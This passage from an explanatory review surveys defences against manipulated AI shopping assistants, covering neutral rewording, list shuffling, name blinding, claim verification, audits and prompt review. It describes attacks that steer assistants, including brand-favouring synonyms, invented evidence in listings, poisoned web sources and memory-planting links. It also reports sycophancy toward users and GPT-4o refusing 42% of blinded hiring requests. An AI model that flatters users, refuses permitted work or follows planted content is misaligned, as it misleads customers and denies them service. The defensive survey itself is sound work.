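| Ask again in neutral wording | Opinions about hobbies, relationships and health | None yet |
| Shuffle the list | Multiple-choice questions, product rankings | Persuasive text still works |
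| Hide names | Genes, shares, job applicants | None yet |
| Verify claims | Safety claims that agents read | Proposed for product listings |
| Review changes to prompts | No controlled test | None yet |
| Warn users | No controlled test | None yet |

**Neutral wording.** In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) presented the same claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as questions and as statements of belief. LLM judges rated how much each response flattered the user or deferred to their view. Responses to the questions scored close to zero, while responses to the statements scored much higher.

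They then tried three ways to correct this. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the scores by 0.62 on the log-odds scale of their statistical model. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering lowered them by 0.97, and having a separate model rewrite it lowered them by 1.68. The separate model probably helped most because the answering model never saw the original statement.

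In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in six models without making them ignore real evidence.

Neither study tested prompts like those of Lin and colleagues, in which someone had picked synonyms to favour a brand. Rewriting such a prompt should often undo the effect, because it replaces the chosen words. But the new wording may also favour a brand, and a careless rewrite could drop something the customer wanted. If the customer asked for a "reliable" laptop, the word may favour a brand and still be a real requirement.

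**Shuffling** a list removes any advantage an item gets from its position, but it does not counter manipulative text. The text TAP added worked even though Nimase and colleagues had shuffled every list.

In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) ran the same task with real names and with codes in their place, then compared the results. Claude had to pick the 20 best drug targets from 100 genes, using only the data in the prompt. For colorectal cancer, it ranked the well-known gene KRAS first when it could see the name and fifth when it couldn't. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 across four cancers, and 35% when a model picked undervalued shares from the S&P 500.

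Both versions included all 11 approved drug targets among the candidates, so the test could not show that either gave better answers. Cuccarese doesn't claim that hiding names improves the answers. What a model knows about a name can be useful. For example, a laptop brand may have a good repair record that the laptop's description leaves out. The shop could therefore use the comparison as an audit and have someone review the cases where the name changed the recommendation. It should also run the named version twice to see how much the recommendations change by chance.

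*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to disregard a name left bias in place. It also let models send the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy can't use details it doesn't have, but the models sometimes made mistakes when preparing its question.

Other details can reveal a hidden name. Cuccarese notes that a company's size and sector identify most of the largest firms, and an unusual screen size could identify a laptop. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that cultural details in job applications could reveal an applicant's background even with the names removed.

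Hiding names can also cause new problems. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), removing names eliminated nearly all of a small advantage for female applicants, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name. Neutral codes such as "Laptop 1" might avoid refusals, though the shop would need to shuffle them in case the model favors the number 1.

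In Chu and Hou's skincare tests, hiding the brand names would have removed the famous brand's advantage over identical products but left the invented clinical trial in place.

The most direct defence against invented evidence is to check it. Yu and colleagues propose a second judge that would compare a listing's claims with the search and the rest of the catalogue, but they have not built one. A shop selling laptops, for example, could keep battery life in a field that only its staff can fill in, and tell the assistant to ignore any battery life figure given elsewhere.

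Checking claims against the web works only if the sources are independent. Suppose one independent report of a 16-hour battery is 3-to-1 evidence that the figure is true. Three such reports together provide 27-to-1 evidence, but three copies of the manufacturer's press release still provide 3-to-1 evidence at most. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) marks research agents partly on this principle, giving no credit for evidence quality to an agent that counts reposts as separate sources. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) uses it in a defence for agents that weighs a safety claim by how independent its sources are.

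A shop can also audit the whole assistant by testing it on descriptions that differ only in ways the shop chooses. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audits AI search this way, swapping real and invented brand names on the same product page and rewriting the page in different styles.

A badly designed audit can find a bias that isn't there. *Beyond the Name* compared pairs of job applications more than 41,000 times. When a standard design forced the model to choose one applicant from each pair, one group appeared to win only 39% as often as the other, but layout and position had caused the gap. An audit of the laptop assistant should therefore put each laptop in every position equally often and let the model rate two laptops as equal.

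### Reviewing prompts and warning users

Software teams commonly use version control, which records every change to a file, who made it and when. They can also require a second person to approve each change. Doing the same for system prompts and templates would help a shop find out who changed its assistant's instructions and undo the change. This recommendation is based on ordinary software practice, not experiments, and these safeguards can fail, as they did when somebody got around xAI's review process to change Grok's prompt.

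A reviewer would spot a new instruction to promote the Alder but could easily approve a change from one adjective to another. The shop could easily detect large effects by running both versions of the prompt on the same requests. It needs about 60 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% share from a 30% share at the usual significance level. It needs about 3,800 from each to tell 10% from 12%, a difference closer to the average effect of Lin and colleagues' synonyms.

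The shop can't review prompts that its customers bring from elsewhere. Microsoft advises users to check where an AI link leads before clicking it, to avoid pasting prompts from untrusted sources, and to look through the assistant's saved memories for entries they don't remember creating. It also recommends that security teams search emails and chat messages for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Someone could avoid this search by choosing other words, and Microsoft gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

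Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are more useful because a customer can check them, whereas the explanation may omit what influenced the model. Asking the assistant to reveal hidden instructions is also unreliable. In the tests with invented evidence, GPT-4o consistently refused to do so, and DeepSeek and Claude revealed only part of the hidden text.

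Warnings of this kind help people notice instructions that look out of place. They help little against a suggested question with a few well-chosen synonyms, because it usually looks ordinary. Customers can avoid that problem by typing the question themselves, but the assistant will still read the manufacturers' descriptions.
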